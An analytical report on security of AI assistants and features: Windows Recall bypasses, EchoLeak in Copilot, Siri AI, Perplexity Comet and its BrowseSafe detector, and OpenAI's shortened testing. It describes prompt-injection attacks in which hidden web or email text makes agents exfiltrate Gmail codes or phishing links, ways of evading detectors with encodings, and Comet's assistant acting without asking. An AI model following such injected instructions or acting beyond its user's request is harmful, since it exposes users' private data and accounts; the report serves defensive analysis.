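In December 2024, soon after the Insider preview began, testers caught Recall saving credit card numbers despite the filter, according to Tom's Guide's *Microsoft's Windows Recall is reportedly still capturing passwords and Social Security numbers* (2025). The technology site The Register tested the released version in August 2025 and found that the filter still failed "in many cases".

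The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster* describes uneven results from Recall's filter for sensitive information. The filter blocked a bank's account numbers and the card details on Microsoft's own shopping site, but let Recall save the same bank's balance and deposit screens. Microsoft never promised to hide balances. It did list passwords and national ID numbers, but claimed only that the filter "helps reduce" how many Recall stores. Someone who hears that Recall has a filter for sensitive information will probably expect more protection than that.

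Beaumont tested Recall again in the spring of 2025. Pixel Envy's *Microsoft Is Bringing Recall Back to Windows* reports that he found setup and security had improved, but app developers still had no way to keep their apps out of the screenshots. Schneier on Security's *Signal Blocks Windows Recall* (2025) explains how the developers of Signal, a private messaging app, got around this in May. Recall doesn't save copyright-protected video, so they used a copyright protection tool to hide Signal's chats. Without such protection, a person who had never turned Recall on could still have their messages recorded on a friend's computer.

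### TotalRecall Reloaded

In 2026 Hagenah produced a new tool, TotalRecall Reloaded, which targets the program that shows users their screenshots. That program runs outside the enclave and has little protection from other software on the computer. Once the user has passed the Windows Hello check, the tool can take screenshots, text and other details as they pass through the program. It needs only an ordinary user account. Hagenah did not try to break the encryption, which he considers sound, and he called the enclave "rock solid".

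iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* gives the dates. Hagenah sent Microsoft the full details, including his source code, on 6 March. Microsoft closed the case on 3 April and said the behaviour was within Recall's "documented security design". Hagenah then published the tool. Beaumont confirmed that it worked and noted that it set off no antivirus alerts, according to The BL:UF.

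Microsoft's argument is reasonable because Windows generally gives a program the same rights as the person who runs it, so malware in someone's account can already read their documents. If Microsoft treated every such case as a vulnerability, it would have to redesign much of Windows. Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 Recall tool exposes data risks* reports that Microsoft also pointed to Recall's timeouts and limits on repeated queries.

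Microsoft had described this kind of attack when it presented the redesign, saying that the time limit on each sign-in "restricts attempts by latent malware" to exploit the user's sign-in and steal data. Most readers would have taken this as an answer to the main danger researchers had raised in 2024, malware in the user's own account, although "restricts" doesn't mean "prevents". During the months of expert testing, this route was either missed or found and accepted.

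The redesign still made a big difference. In 2024 an infostealer could copy the whole database whenever the computer was on. With the new version, the user has to pass a face or fingerprint check first. However, Pureinfotech notes that the tool can trigger the check itself, and plenty of people would look at the camera without wondering why Windows had asked.

Microsoft's argument doesn't cover everything Hagenah found. According to iTnews, he could also delete Recall data, read some details and extract screenshots without a Windows Hello check. Extracting screenshots this way seems to contradict the design Microsoft described in September 2024, in which screenshots are available only after that check.

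The Hacker News reported a flaw in another Windows enclave in *Four-Byte Write and Timing Bug Let Researchers Run Code in Windows SmartScreen* (2026). Researchers with access to a computer ran their own code inside the enclave of SmartScreen, a feature that warns about dangerous sites and downloads. Microsoft patched the flaw in September 2026. The flaw was not in Recall, but it is a reason not to treat enclaves as unbreakable.

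Few people are exposed to this, because Recall is off by default and, according to a GeekWire figure that The BL:UF repeats, fewer than 10% of Windows 11 computers can run it. Some organisations have ruled it out anyway, including the University of Pennsylvania, whose security office told administrators to disable it and called the risk "substantial and unacceptable".

Microsoft now seems to be trying a less intrusive idea. Simões (2026), in *Windows 11 tem novo Recall e desta vez não vai espiar nada*, reported in October that the company was testing Context Vault, a tool that resembles Recall but doesn't monitor the screen. Judging by TechRadar's headline, *Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall*, some people already dislike it.

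### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Recall's worst flaw was an unprotected file, whereas EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, came from prompt injection. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant for office work that can draw on an employee's emails, Teams chats and stored files. The company Aim Security found that an outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions and later receive private data from Copilot. The employee didn't have to click on anything, only ask Copilot an ordinary question that led it to the email. The attack could expose anything Copilot had retrieved for that employee, and it got past the classifiers Microsoft used to catch hidden instructions.

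Microsoft listed the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 and rated it critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The score is based on how much damage an attack could do and how little the attacker needs to carry it out.

Aim Security reported the EchoLeak flaw to Microsoft privately in January 2025 and published its findings in June, after Microsoft had fixed the flaw on its own servers. Customers didn't have to install anything. The flaw was serious, but Microsoft said it had not affected any customers, so EchoLeak was a proof of concept.

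The repair took about five months, longer than Google needed for either of the Gemini attacks. Businesses kept using Copilot throughout, and they couldn't take precautions against a flaw they hadn't heard of. Publishing the details early would have been a bad idea, because criminals could have used them against paying customers at once. When Hagenah published the first TotalRecall early, Recall had no customers yet to attack.

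### Agents in Windows 11

In November 2025 Microsoft began testing AI agents in Windows 11 that can open apps and work on files while the user does something else. This time it started with Windows Insiders. The features were off by default, and only an administrator could turn them on.

Each agent gets its own Windows account and a separate desktop. Windows can then limit what the agent opens, just as it stops one family member from reading another's files, and can record the agent's actions separately from the user's. The limits resemble Chrome's origin sets but apply to folders instead of websites.

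At first Microsoft said the agents had access to six of the user's folders, including Documents, Desktop and Downloads. In December it clarified that an agent must ask for access first, and that the user can allow it once, always allow it or refuse.

The choice of folders weakens the protection. Most people keep their private files in Documents or on the desktop, while Downloads is full of files from strangers. An agent with access to all three folders could read a hostile instruction in a downloaded file and then open a private file, such as a tax return.

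Microsoft openly warned on its support page that hidden text in a document or an app could override an agent's instructions and make it steal data or install malware. It advised people to turn the features on only if they understood the security implications. That advice is sound for Windows Insiders, who chose to run unfinished software, but it would be much less useful to the general public. Few people could judge how likely such an attack is to succeed, and Microsoft didn't give a success rate that would help them.

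## Siri: a delayed release

In June 2024 Apple announced a more personal version of Siri, the voice assistant on its phones and computers. It would search a user's messages, emails and photos to answer questions, and carry out tasks inside apps. Apple released it 27 months later, on 14 September 2026, as a beta called Siri AI. Apple executives attributed the delay to quality problems and did not cite security as a reason.

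### Apple's reasons for the delay

Apple postponed the features in March 2025. Three months later Craig Federighi, who runs Apple's software engineering, explained the delay, saying of the first version, "This just doesn't work reliably enough to be an Apple product" (Peters, 2025, *Craig Federighi confirms Apple’s first attempt at an AI Siri wasn’t good*). According to Chang and Chen, in *Apple pushes Siri overhaul to 2026 after initial AI Framework rebuild*, Apple was by then rebuilding Siri on a more advanced architecture and aiming for a 2026 release.

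Mike Rockwell, who took over Siri in 2025, gave a slightly different account in June 2026. In 9to5Mac's *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*, he said the first version added tool use to the old Siri. "We had it working," he said, but it fell short of what the team wanted, so they rebuilt Siri from scratch.

The two accounts are compatible, because software can work in a demonstration and still fail too often for daily use. Suppose an errand takes five steps and Siri gets each one right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, it completes the errand

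0.95^5 ≈ 77%

of the time. Most people would stop using an assistant that failed at nearly a quarter of its errands.

Some outsiders suspected that security was the cause. In March 2025 Simon Willison wrote that he had a hunch about this, because the new Siri would read private data and strangers' messages and also act for the user. He described the risk well, but Apple has never confirmed his guess. Apple sells its products partly on privacy, so it had some reason to mention security if that was the obstacle, but admitting that the Siri in its advertisements was unsafe would have been embarrassing. The public evidence supports reliability and architecture as the causes, rather than security.

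### The news summaries Apple withdrew

Two months before it postponed Siri, Apple had withdrawn part of another AI feature. The feature, released in late 2024, condensed a stack of iPhone notifications into a line or two. In December the BBC complained that a summary of its alerts falsely said that the man accused of murdering an American insurance executive had shot himself. In January another summary named a winner of the world darts championship before the final had taken place.

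Apple first planned to label the summaries more clearly as AI-generated. On 16 January 2025, about five weeks after the BBC's complaint, it switched them off for news and entertainment apps in a test version of iOS 18.3. The public version followed later that month.

A language model had turned real headlines into false ones, and the phones displayed them under the BBC's name, even though nobody had attacked the phones. Beta testers had used the summaries for about three months before release, so either the testers missed the problem or Apple considered it tolerable. The same kind of mistake could do more damage in the new Siri, which might act on a message it had misread.

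### What the delay cost

Apple had advertised the personalised Siri as a reason to buy the iPhone 16, and in March 2025 it withdrew a television advertisement showing the feature. Customers sued that month for false advertising. Shareholders sued in June, alleging that Apple had misled them about its progress. Apple could have avoided both kinds of claim by not announcing the personalised Siri until it worked, so they are better attributed to the early announcement than to the length of testing.

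The delay also changed who runs AI at Apple. Apple put Rockwell in charge of Siri in the spring of 2025, and in December it announced that its head of AI, John Giannandrea, would retire. Amar Subramanya joined as vice president of AI.

An effect on sales is harder to find. According to Counterpoint figures reported by MacRumors, the iPhone 17 range outsold the iPhone 16 range by 14% in its first ten days in the United States and China, while the new Siri was still missing. Apple's sales in China that October were 37% higher than a year earlier, but the Chinese figures are poor evidence about Siri because Apple's AI features weren't available there. Counterpoint, a research firm, attributed the growth mainly to people replacing phones they had bought during the pandemic. Sales might have been higher still with the new Siri, but the delay didn't stop people from buying iPhones.

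Apple's share price fell by almost 2% after the company unveiled the new Siri on 8 June 2026, Michigan Public (2026) reported, though a one-day change is weak evidence of a product's value.

At that event Federighi presented Apple's slower pace as a virtue. MacRumors' *Craig Federighi Swipes at AI Rivals Who Are 'Racing Forward'* (2026) quotes him criticising companies that pursue "AI for the sake of AI". Apple did hold back a product that wasn't ready, but it had also advertised it for months. Unlike a company whose only product is an assistant, Apple could wait because it earns its money from devices that sell well without a better Siri.

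### Who received Siri AI

Siri AI arrived with iOS 27 and the matching software for Apple's other devices. On iPhones, it requires a 15 Pro, a 15 Pro Max, or any iPhone 16 or later, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 27*. It also runs on iPads and Macs with an M1 chip or later, the newest iPad mini, the MacBook Neo, the Vision Pro headset, and recent Apple Watches paired with a supported iPhone, according to Apple's *WWDC26* (2026). The beta began in English only. French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish were due in October, according to iPhone in Canada's *Apple Confirms iOS 27 Release Date* (2026).

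Apple left out China while it worked through regulatory requirements there. In the European Union, it offered Siri AI on Macs and the Vision Pro but not on iPhones, iPads or watches. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that requires the largest technology platforms to give rivals access on equal terms.

Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) argues that regulators' reading of the law would require Apple to let any company's assistant read private data and control other apps as soon as Siri AI launched. Apple warned that attackers can hijack AI systems to steal passwords and photos, or to change files and account settings. It proposed an intermediary called Trusted System Agent, through which other assistants could use the same features as Siri, and wanted to introduce it over 18 months, but the European Commission refused.

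The Commission replied the next day that nothing in the law prevented the launch. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption, during which no other assistant would have had an equal chance with iPhone users. He compared the request to asking a police officer for an exemption from the speed limit (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*). He also said Apple had failed to develop a way of giving rivals access that met EU privacy and security standards (Pixel Envy, *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*).

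Apple's "gradual rollout" and the Commission's "exemption" probably refer to the same 18 months. The dispute is about how much access competitors should get and when, and isn't evidence that anyone found a flaw in Siri. Apple was willing to give Siri AI to Europeans on Macs, which the Commission hasn't brought under these rules. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, discussed the matter with the EU's technology commissioner on 30 June (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks*), but European iPhones still lacked Siri AI in September.

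The exclusion also kept developers in the EU from trying the new Siri features on iPhones, iPads or watches before the release, so Apple lost a large group of people who might have found faults.

### Three months of public testing

Apple released the developer beta on 8 June 2026 and a public beta in July, so outsiders could test Siri AI for 98 days before the September release. Anthropic took slightly longer, 114 days, to expand its Chrome extension from 1,000 users to every paid plan. Apple spent most of the long wait for Siri building it twice, and the public test fitted the company's usual summer schedule.

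People who tried the betas mainly learned whether Siri was useful. *iOS 27's new Siri delivers in every single way I'd hoped for* (Christoffel, 2026) gave a very favourable verdict after more than a month. *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone* (Christoffel, 2026) describes a test in which the reviewer David Pogue tried 125 requests during release week. Tests like these can find the kind of reliability problem that made the first version fail, but they don't show what happens when someone sends the user a hostile email.

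Apple's published figures are also mostly about quality. The new Siri runs on models that Apple built with Google, and Apple had human graders compare them with its 2025 models. The graders preferred the new server model's answer on 64.7% of text prompts and the old one's on 8.7%, with no preference on the rest. On a five-point scale, the new voice scored 4.15 and the old one 3.87.

Apple described its safety work but gave no figures. It used separate guardrail models for different languages and had people attack the models, with native speakers refining the attacks. It reported "significant progress" without saying how often the models failed before or fail now. This work is aimed at sensitive content, which is a different problem from prompt injection. Apple promised to publish a technical report with more evaluations later that summer.

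Apple used the technology behind Gemini for Siri. However, *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI* (Miller, 2026) reports Federighi's statement that Siri uses none of the models Google offers its customers, nor Google's systems for running them. A Gemini score in a public contest is therefore weak evidence about Siri, and the safeguards Google built into Chrome don't come with the model.

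### Defences against prompt injection

Apple's engineers answered a question about prompt injection at the June conference. Apple's *Privacy and Security Group Lab* (2026) summarises their approach as limiting what the model may do and treating untrusted content "as data, not instructions". Fixed rules can limit the model's actions, but treating content as data still depends partly on the model.

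In another session, an Apple engineer told app developers about Willison's "lethal trifecta", the idea that an assistant is most dangerous when it can read private data, is exposed to content from strangers, and can send information out. Siri AI meets all three conditions. If a user asks when a friend's flight lands, Siri may search an inbox that also contains a stranger's email, and it can send messages. Crosley, in *Apple's First-Party Answer to Prompt Injection*, reads Apple's advice as putting fixed limits first and reinforcing them with model-based defences. This approach is sensible and close to what the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises.

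But Apple doesn't appear to have published an attack success rate for Siri, with or without these defences, so nobody outside the company can tell whether Siri improved between the first beta and the release.

*Rotten Apples* describes an attack on one of Apple's earlier models, the small language model built into iPhones and Macs. The researchers work at RSAC, which runs a large annual security conference. 9to5Mac reported that the attack succeeded in 76 of 100 trials, so its true success rate was probably between about 68% and 84%. RSAC told Apple about the attack in October 2025, and Apple strengthened its defences in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4 before the researchers published in April 2026. Apple didn't explain the changes in detail. AppleInsider reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack against real victims.

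The 76% figure doesn't apply to Siri AI, which uses newer models and can do much more than the one RSAC attacked. But the result shows that running a model on the phone doesn't protect it from prompt injection. The hostile text arrives in an email or a web page, so keeping the user's data on the phone doesn't block it.

### Inspecting Private Cloud Compute

Apple has been much more open about its servers. Siri handles what it can on the device and sends larger requests to Private Cloud Compute, a system Apple introduced in 2024. Apple designed the system so that outsiders could check its privacy promises, which customers of most cloud services have to take on trust.

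The servers should keep nothing after they answer a request, and the people who run them should have no special way to look inside. An attacker shouldn't be able to single out one person's requests. Apple publishes the software so that researchers can inspect it, and its devices trust only software that Apple has cryptographically approved. Through the bug bounty, researchers can also use live servers in a special research mode.

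In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, where its most capable model handles complex reasoning and tool use. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a permanent, checkable record of every Google machine in the system. For parts that could leak user data if someone tampered with them, Apple relies on security checks rooted in hardware from at least two independent suppliers.

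Not all of these protections were in place when the betas began. Apple wrote that it would phase them in over the summer and give researchers more details later in the year. In June, Sullivan (2026) noted in *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* that outsiders could not yet inspect the Google-hosted servers. Some beta testers were therefore sending requests to an unfinished system that nobody independent had checked.

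Inspecting the servers also can't show whether Siri resists prompt injection. If a hidden instruction made Siri send a private photo to a stranger, the server could still process the request correctly, delete everything afterwards and show no sign of tampering. Apple's guarantees cover only its own system. Its engineers reminded developers that when an app sends data to another company's model, that company's rules apply.

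### Rewards for finding flaws

Apple's bug bounty reflects the same priorities, offering up to $2 million for the most serious attacks on its devices, with bonuses that can take the total above $5 million. The table lists Apple's published rewards for the categories most relevant to Siri.

| Finding | Maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code on Private Cloud Compute through a remote attack | $1,000,000 |
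| Reading a user's request data through a remote attack | $250,000 |
| Reading it from a privileged position on the network | $150,000 |
| Getting sensitive data from an iPhone with a malicious app | $100,000 |
| Data exposed by a mistake in how Apple set up the servers | $50,000 |
| Prompt injection against Siri | No listed category |

Apple considers rewarding reports of any flaw that affects users' security, even outside its categories, so a prompt injection that made Siri reveal someone's messages might well qualify. But a researcher can't know the amount in advance. Google, by contrast, names prompt injection in its own programme. Apple also requires "a reliable way to reproduce the issue", which is hard to provide for an attack that works one time in twenty.

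Apple pays researchers 50% more for reporting flaws in new beta features before the beta ends. This is a good incentive because it rewards them for looking before most customers have the software.

During the Siri beta, Apple limited how many open bug reports each researcher could have. MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026) explains that amateurs using AI had flooded Apple with reports, some about bugs that didn't exist. Researchers can ask for a higher limit, but the cap stopped Bynario, a security start-up, from reporting a macOS bug that could give an attacker unrestricted access to a Mac. It was one of more than 50 macOS bugs that Bynario had found in three weeks using ChatGPT. Apple later contacted Bynario and began reviewing its findings.

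### Since September 2026

As of early December 2026, no researcher appears to have published a successful prompt injection against Siri AI. Four days after the release, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, published *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access* (Klosowski, 2026), which explains how users can restrict what Siri sees through privacy settings.

The lack of published flaws is not yet much reassurance. Researchers lose their reward if they publish before Apple has fixed a flaw, and Apple says it resolves most reports within 90 days. For a flaw reported on launch day, that period runs until 13 December. Publication can take longer. SafeBreach reported its attack through Gemini's message notifications in August 2025 and didn't publish the details until June 2026.

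Siri is also gaining access to more content and apps. In November Apple opened Siri AI to all app developers, with ordinary users to follow, according to *Apple открыла Siri AI всем разработчикам. Но простым пользователям придётся подождать* (Antipov, 2026). Those users will then be able to do by voice tasks they used to open an app for. Later that month Apple was testing iOS 27.3, which lets users ask Siri about the page they are reading in Safari, so Siri will read more text written by strangers. MacRumors also reported that the matching test version of macOS warns users against giving AI apps full control of their Mac.

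## Perplexity Comet: a start-up's browser

Perplexity, a Californian search company founded in 2022, had to persuade people to switch from the browser they already used to its own, Comet. Comet has an assistant in a side panel that can summarise pages, send emails and buy things. Perplexity made Comet free to everyone less than three months after launch, while outside researchers were still finding ways to make the assistant act against its user's interests.

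### From $200 a month to free

Perplexity gave a few Windows users a beta of Comet in June 2025, according to Engadget's *Perplexity's Comet AI browser is available now for $200 per month*. On 9 July, Perplexity launched the browser for subscribers to its $200-a-month Max plan and some people on a waiting list. It dropped the charge on 2 October and said that millions had joined the list by then, as PPC Land reported. Anthropic was still piloting its Chrome extension at the time.

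Perplexity released Comet for Android on 20 November. A company spokeswoman told Bloomberg Government that many phone makers and mobile networks had asked to include it. The iPhone version followed on 18 March 2026.

Perplexity also made a deal with Samsung that covers its assistant, not the Comet browser. Samsung's *Galaxy AI Expands Multi-Agent Ecosystem To Give Users More Choice and Flexibility* (2026) announced in February that new flagship Galaxy phones would give Perplexity's agent access to the phone's apps, including Notes, Gallery, Reminder and Calendar. Owners have to log in to Perplexity and choose it as their default assistant, according to Samsung's help page. A month later Samsung (2026) released a Windows version of its browser that includes an assistant made with Perplexity, starting in South Korea and the United States.

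Researchers had already attacked Gemini with malicious text in calendar invitations, and an agent that reads Samsung Calendar can be exposed to the same kind of text. Nobody appears to have published a test of the Samsung version.

### What Comet did without asking

Comet's assistant can see the open page and the browsing history, and can operate the browser much as a person would. United Nations University warned organisations that the assistant can access all the browser's cookies, session tokens and credentials. Other systems therefore treat whatever it does as the user's own activity.

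At launch, the assistant could take several actions after a single instruction. In a demonstration that summer, a user clicked a button to summarise a page, and the assistant then opened other sites, read the user's email and posted a comment without asking permission for any of these actions.

In November 2025, Perplexity added a visible record of the assistant's actions and new controls over logins and purchases, according to ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*. Comet had been free for about a month by then. Anthropic's pilot had asked for confirmation before purchases from the start.

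### The flaw Brave reported

The demonstration came from Brave, a rival browser maker. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, explains that Comet passed part of a web page to its language model without separating that text from the user's request. Anyone who could post a comment on a page could therefore give the assistant instructions.

In the proof of concept, a hidden comment on Reddit made the assistant collect the user's email address and a one-time login code from Gmail, then publish both where the attacker could read them. The attacker could then take over the user's Perplexity account. The assistant had the same access to any bank, company system or cloud storage where the user was logged in, though the demonstration didn't target these.

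Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025, 16 days after the launch. Perplexity acknowledged it and issued a fix within two days, but Brave retested on 28 July and found the fix incomplete. On 13 August the flaw appeared to be patched, and Brave published the details a week later. Further testing then showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack, so Brave reported it again.

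Brave is developing its own browser agent, so it had a commercial reason to look for flaws in Comet. But Perplexity accepted the report, and Brave's advice was sensible, since an assistant doesn't need access to a user's email to summarise a Reddit page. Brave also proposed independently checking each action against the user's request, which is roughly what Google's User Alignment Critic does.

In October, four days after Comet became free, ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025) showed that hidden prompts could make the assistant display phishing links. Perplexity raised its rating of the flaw's severity after the report was published. Brave described two more flaws in AI browsers the same month, and Willison noted that it wasn't clear whether the companies had fixed either.

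### An audit published ten months later

Public documents available in 2025 suggested that no outsider had tested Comet before launch. The AI Agent Index, a survey of what developers disclose, found no published safety evaluation specific to Comet and no published outside testing as of its December 2025 cutoff.

Perplexity hired a good security firm, Trail of Bits, to audit Comet. The firm's *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes the audit, which took place in April 2025, about three months before the launch. The testers mapped how data could move between the user's computer and Perplexity's servers. Tools that fetched pages, controlled the browser or searched the browsing history all created routes between the two, and an attacker might use any of these routes to steal private data.

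The testers then found four ways to disguise instructions to the assistant on a web page, such as presenting them as a security check or a message from the user. They built five working attacks, each of which sent the user's Gmail messages to an attacker's server when the user asked the assistant to summarize a malicious page. Trail of Bits didn't report how often the attacks succeeded.

One of the attacks worked only because the testers had made typing errors. When they corrected the spelling, the assistant recognised the message as a fraud. A company that tested only the corrected version would have recorded that its defences worked.

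Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, said the audit had helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". That is hard to reconcile with Brave's finding in July that the assistant, when asked for a summary, again opened Gmail and sent out what it found there. Perhaps Perplexity blocked the particular attacks from April but didn't fix the underlying weakness, that the assistant took instructions from web pages. Trail of Bits doesn't describe a retest, so readers can't check this.

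Trail of Bits published its account on 20 February 2026, ten months after the audit and more than four months after Comet became free. Perplexity had good reason to keep the attacks secret until it had fixed them, but it could have said in July that testers had extracted Gmail data in five ways, that it had made changes, and whether the attacks still worked. Someone deciding whether to log in to their email in Comet would have wanted to know that. Brave's researchers might also have built on the earlier findings instead of discovering a similar attack themselves, and other companies building browser agents that summer could have tried the same techniques on their own products.

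### BrowseSafe and its 91%

In November 2025 Perplexity released BrowseSafe, a model that checks web pages for prompt injections, along with the benchmark it had used to train and test the model. In *BrowseSafe*, Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025) based the benchmark on 100,000 anonymised outputs from a browser agent with millions of users. The layouts and much of the text came from real pages, but the researchers generated the attacks. They produced 14,719 sample pages and kept about a quarter for testing.

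They also added harmless features that look like attacks, because ordinary pages are full of hidden text and form fields. Average accuracy across more than 20 detection models was about 90% on pages with none of these added features and 81% on pages with three.

When BrowseSafe finds an attack anywhere on a page, Perplexity's design withholds the whole page and gives the agent a short notice instead. Anthropic's probes only warn Claude, which still reads the hostile text. Withholding the page is safer when the attack is real, but it makes false alarms more annoying.

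Zhang and colleagues reported a precision of 0.978, which means that 97.8% of the pages BrowseSafe flagged did contain an attack. Its recall, the share of attacks it caught, was 0.841. The headline figure was the F1 score, which combines the two:

2 × 0.978 × 0.841 / (0.978 + 0.841) ≈ 0.904.

The model missed about 16% of attacks, based on its recall. The Decoder reported a detection rate of 91% and concluded that nearly 10% of attacks would get through. The 91% was probably the model's "balanced accuracy" of 0.912, which is the average of the shares of malicious and harmless pages it classified correctly.

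The balanced accuracy also implies that BrowseSafe wrongly flagged about 1.7% of harmless pages. About half of the test pages contained attacks, but real pages rarely do. If one page in 10,000 is malicious, a 1.7% error rate on harmless pages would produce about 170 false alarms for every real attack.

Later data from Perplexity show the same problem in a milder form. Between September 2025 and September 2026, a classifier in its live agent flagged about 603,000 pages. Researchers added a similar number chosen by keyword rules, and three other models voted on whether each page contained an injection. The models confirmed an injection on only 58,036 pages in the combined set. Even if the classifier flagged all of these, roughly nine in ten of its alarms were false by that standard.

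BrowseSafe also did worse on attacks unlike those in its training data. When the researchers left certain hiding places for attacks out of the training data, its F1 score fell from 0.905 to 0.788. The model doesn't check images.

### Lasso's 36%

The security company Lasso tested BrowseSafe over a weekend in December 2025. Dror, Oxenberg and Suisa (2025), in *Red Teaming BrowseSafe*, reported that the model marked 36% of their attacks as safe. They put the attacks inside web page code, as BrowseSafe expects, and disguised many of them with simple, old and well-known encodings that BrowseSafe was poor at recognising.

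The 36% is the share of attacks that the detector missed, not the share that would have succeeded against Comet. Lasso tested BrowseSafe without connecting it to an assistant and counted every missed attack as a successful hack. An assistant might have failed to decode the instructions in some of those attacks or refused to follow them. The figure also depends on which attacks Lasso chose, since a test with more encoded text would have produced a higher figure.

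Lasso Security sells red teaming and guardrails for AI systems, and its post ends by inviting readers to book a demonstration. It advertises 99.8% accuracy in detecting threats for its own product, though its test of BrowseSafe gives readers reason to doubt such figures. Still, BrowseSafe is free to download, so anyone can repeat the test, and the result fits the weakness that Zhang and colleagues had found themselves.

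Lasso's best criticism was of the marketing. Perplexity had told developers there was "no need to build safety rails from scratch", but Zhang and colleagues presented BrowseSafe as one component of a larger system. In TechTalks' *Vulnerability in Perplexity’s BrowseSafe shows why single models can’t stop prompt injection* (2026), Oxenberg warned that developers who install such a model often skip red teaming and monitoring because they think they are secure.

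### Attacks from real websites

In October 2026, Perplexity and its university partners published a much better benchmark in *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They collected 32,187 injections from pages that a live browser agent had read, keeping the wording of each attack but replacing private details around it. Every malicious page is paired with a page that is identical except for the injection, so a detector can't score well just by learning which topics or layouts tend to go with attacks.

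Two new detectors, much smaller than BrowseSafe, came with it. The text detector caught about 98% of attacks in a page's HTML and wrongly flagged 1.35% of harmless pages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrongly flagged about 14% on the same task. But the detector was trained on attacks from the same collection as the test, so it may do less well on new ones, as BrowseSafe did.

A model that can recognise an attack may still obey it. Chen and colleagues asked 15 models to classify pages and, separately, to carry out tasks on them. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had correctly identified that injection as an attack in the classification test. This is a strong argument for a separate detector that can withhold a page, rather than relying on the agent to detect attacks during a task.

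The researchers also let an automated attacker rewrite the injections. It had up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks and could learn from the agent's behaviour after every failure. The last column covers attacks that had to change something in the user's apps or files, not just the agent's answer.

| Model | Original attack | After rewriting | After rewriting, attacks that changed something |
|---|---|---|---|
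| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 82.13% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 90.03% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

The first column suggests that most injections now on the web are too crude to work on these models, which is mildly reassuring. But Kimi K2 looked about as safe as GPT-5.5 against the original attacks and much less safe against the rewritten ones.

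These rates are for language models tested in a simulated environment, without Comet's safeguards. Perplexity doesn't appear to have published an attack success rate for Comet itself.

### A start-up's incentives

Perplexity fixed or reassessed the flaws that Brave and ActiveFence reported, but it rejected a report from the security company SquareX. SquareX said that a hidden feature let Comet's built-in extensions run commands on a user's computer, so anyone who broke into Perplexity's website could reach the devices of all its users. TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims* quotes Perplexity calling this "entirely false" and part of a wider problem of "fake security research". SquareX replied that Perplexity had silently updated Comet, but without a public record of the change, outsiders can't easily tell who was right.

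Perplexity was well funded. Its backers include Jeff Bezos, Nvidia and SoftBank, according to Domus' *What are AI browsers, making "old" browsers useless* (2025), and *An AI Company Just Made Its $200-a-Month Product Totally Free* (Davis, 2025) put its value at around $20 billion. Perplexity built Comet on the same open technology as Chrome, so it didn't have to develop ordinary browser protections such as the same-origin policy. But those protections don't control the assistant, which Perplexity had to secure itself.

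The bigger difference from Google is that Perplexity loses more by waiting. Chrome's users stay with Chrome whether or not it has an agent, so Google could extend auto browse slowly. The assistant was the main reason to switch to Comet. Neowin's *Perplexity's Comet browser is now available on iOS* reported that Perplexity also plans to show personalised adverts based on people's browsing and searches. That business needs many users.

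Releasing Comet early had one security benefit, because Perplexity could collect real attacks only from an agent people were using. Perplexity has also shared more of its detection research than Google has. But neither money nor data explains why Comet launched with an assistant that could read someone's email and post the contents without asking. Perplexity could easily have added a confirmation request, though it would have made the assistant look less impressive.

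## OpenAI's shorter test periods and the pressure to ship

An assistant gets much of its behaviour from the language model inside it, so how long a developer tests a new model matters to everyone who uses products built on it. On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut its testing time. Eight people, OpenAI staff or outside testers, said they had "just days" for evaluations that would normally take several months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025).

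### From months to days

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 after about six months of testing. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* repeats a source's recollection that testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only after two months. Testers with only a week would have had to work about eight times faster to find them. Another source, who knew about the testing of the upcoming o3 model, explained the hurry: "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster".

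Critics also objected to which versions of its models OpenAI tested. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that OpenAI ran some tests on checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during development. A former technical employee called this bad practice because the public gets a different version. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. OpenAI could settle the point by rerunning some of the tests on the released version and publishing both sets of scores.

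OpenAI had also committed to tests in which it would train a model further on specialised material, such as biology, to see how dangerous a determined person could make it. The Financial Times reported that the company had done this only with older, less capable models. Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said automated tests had saved time.

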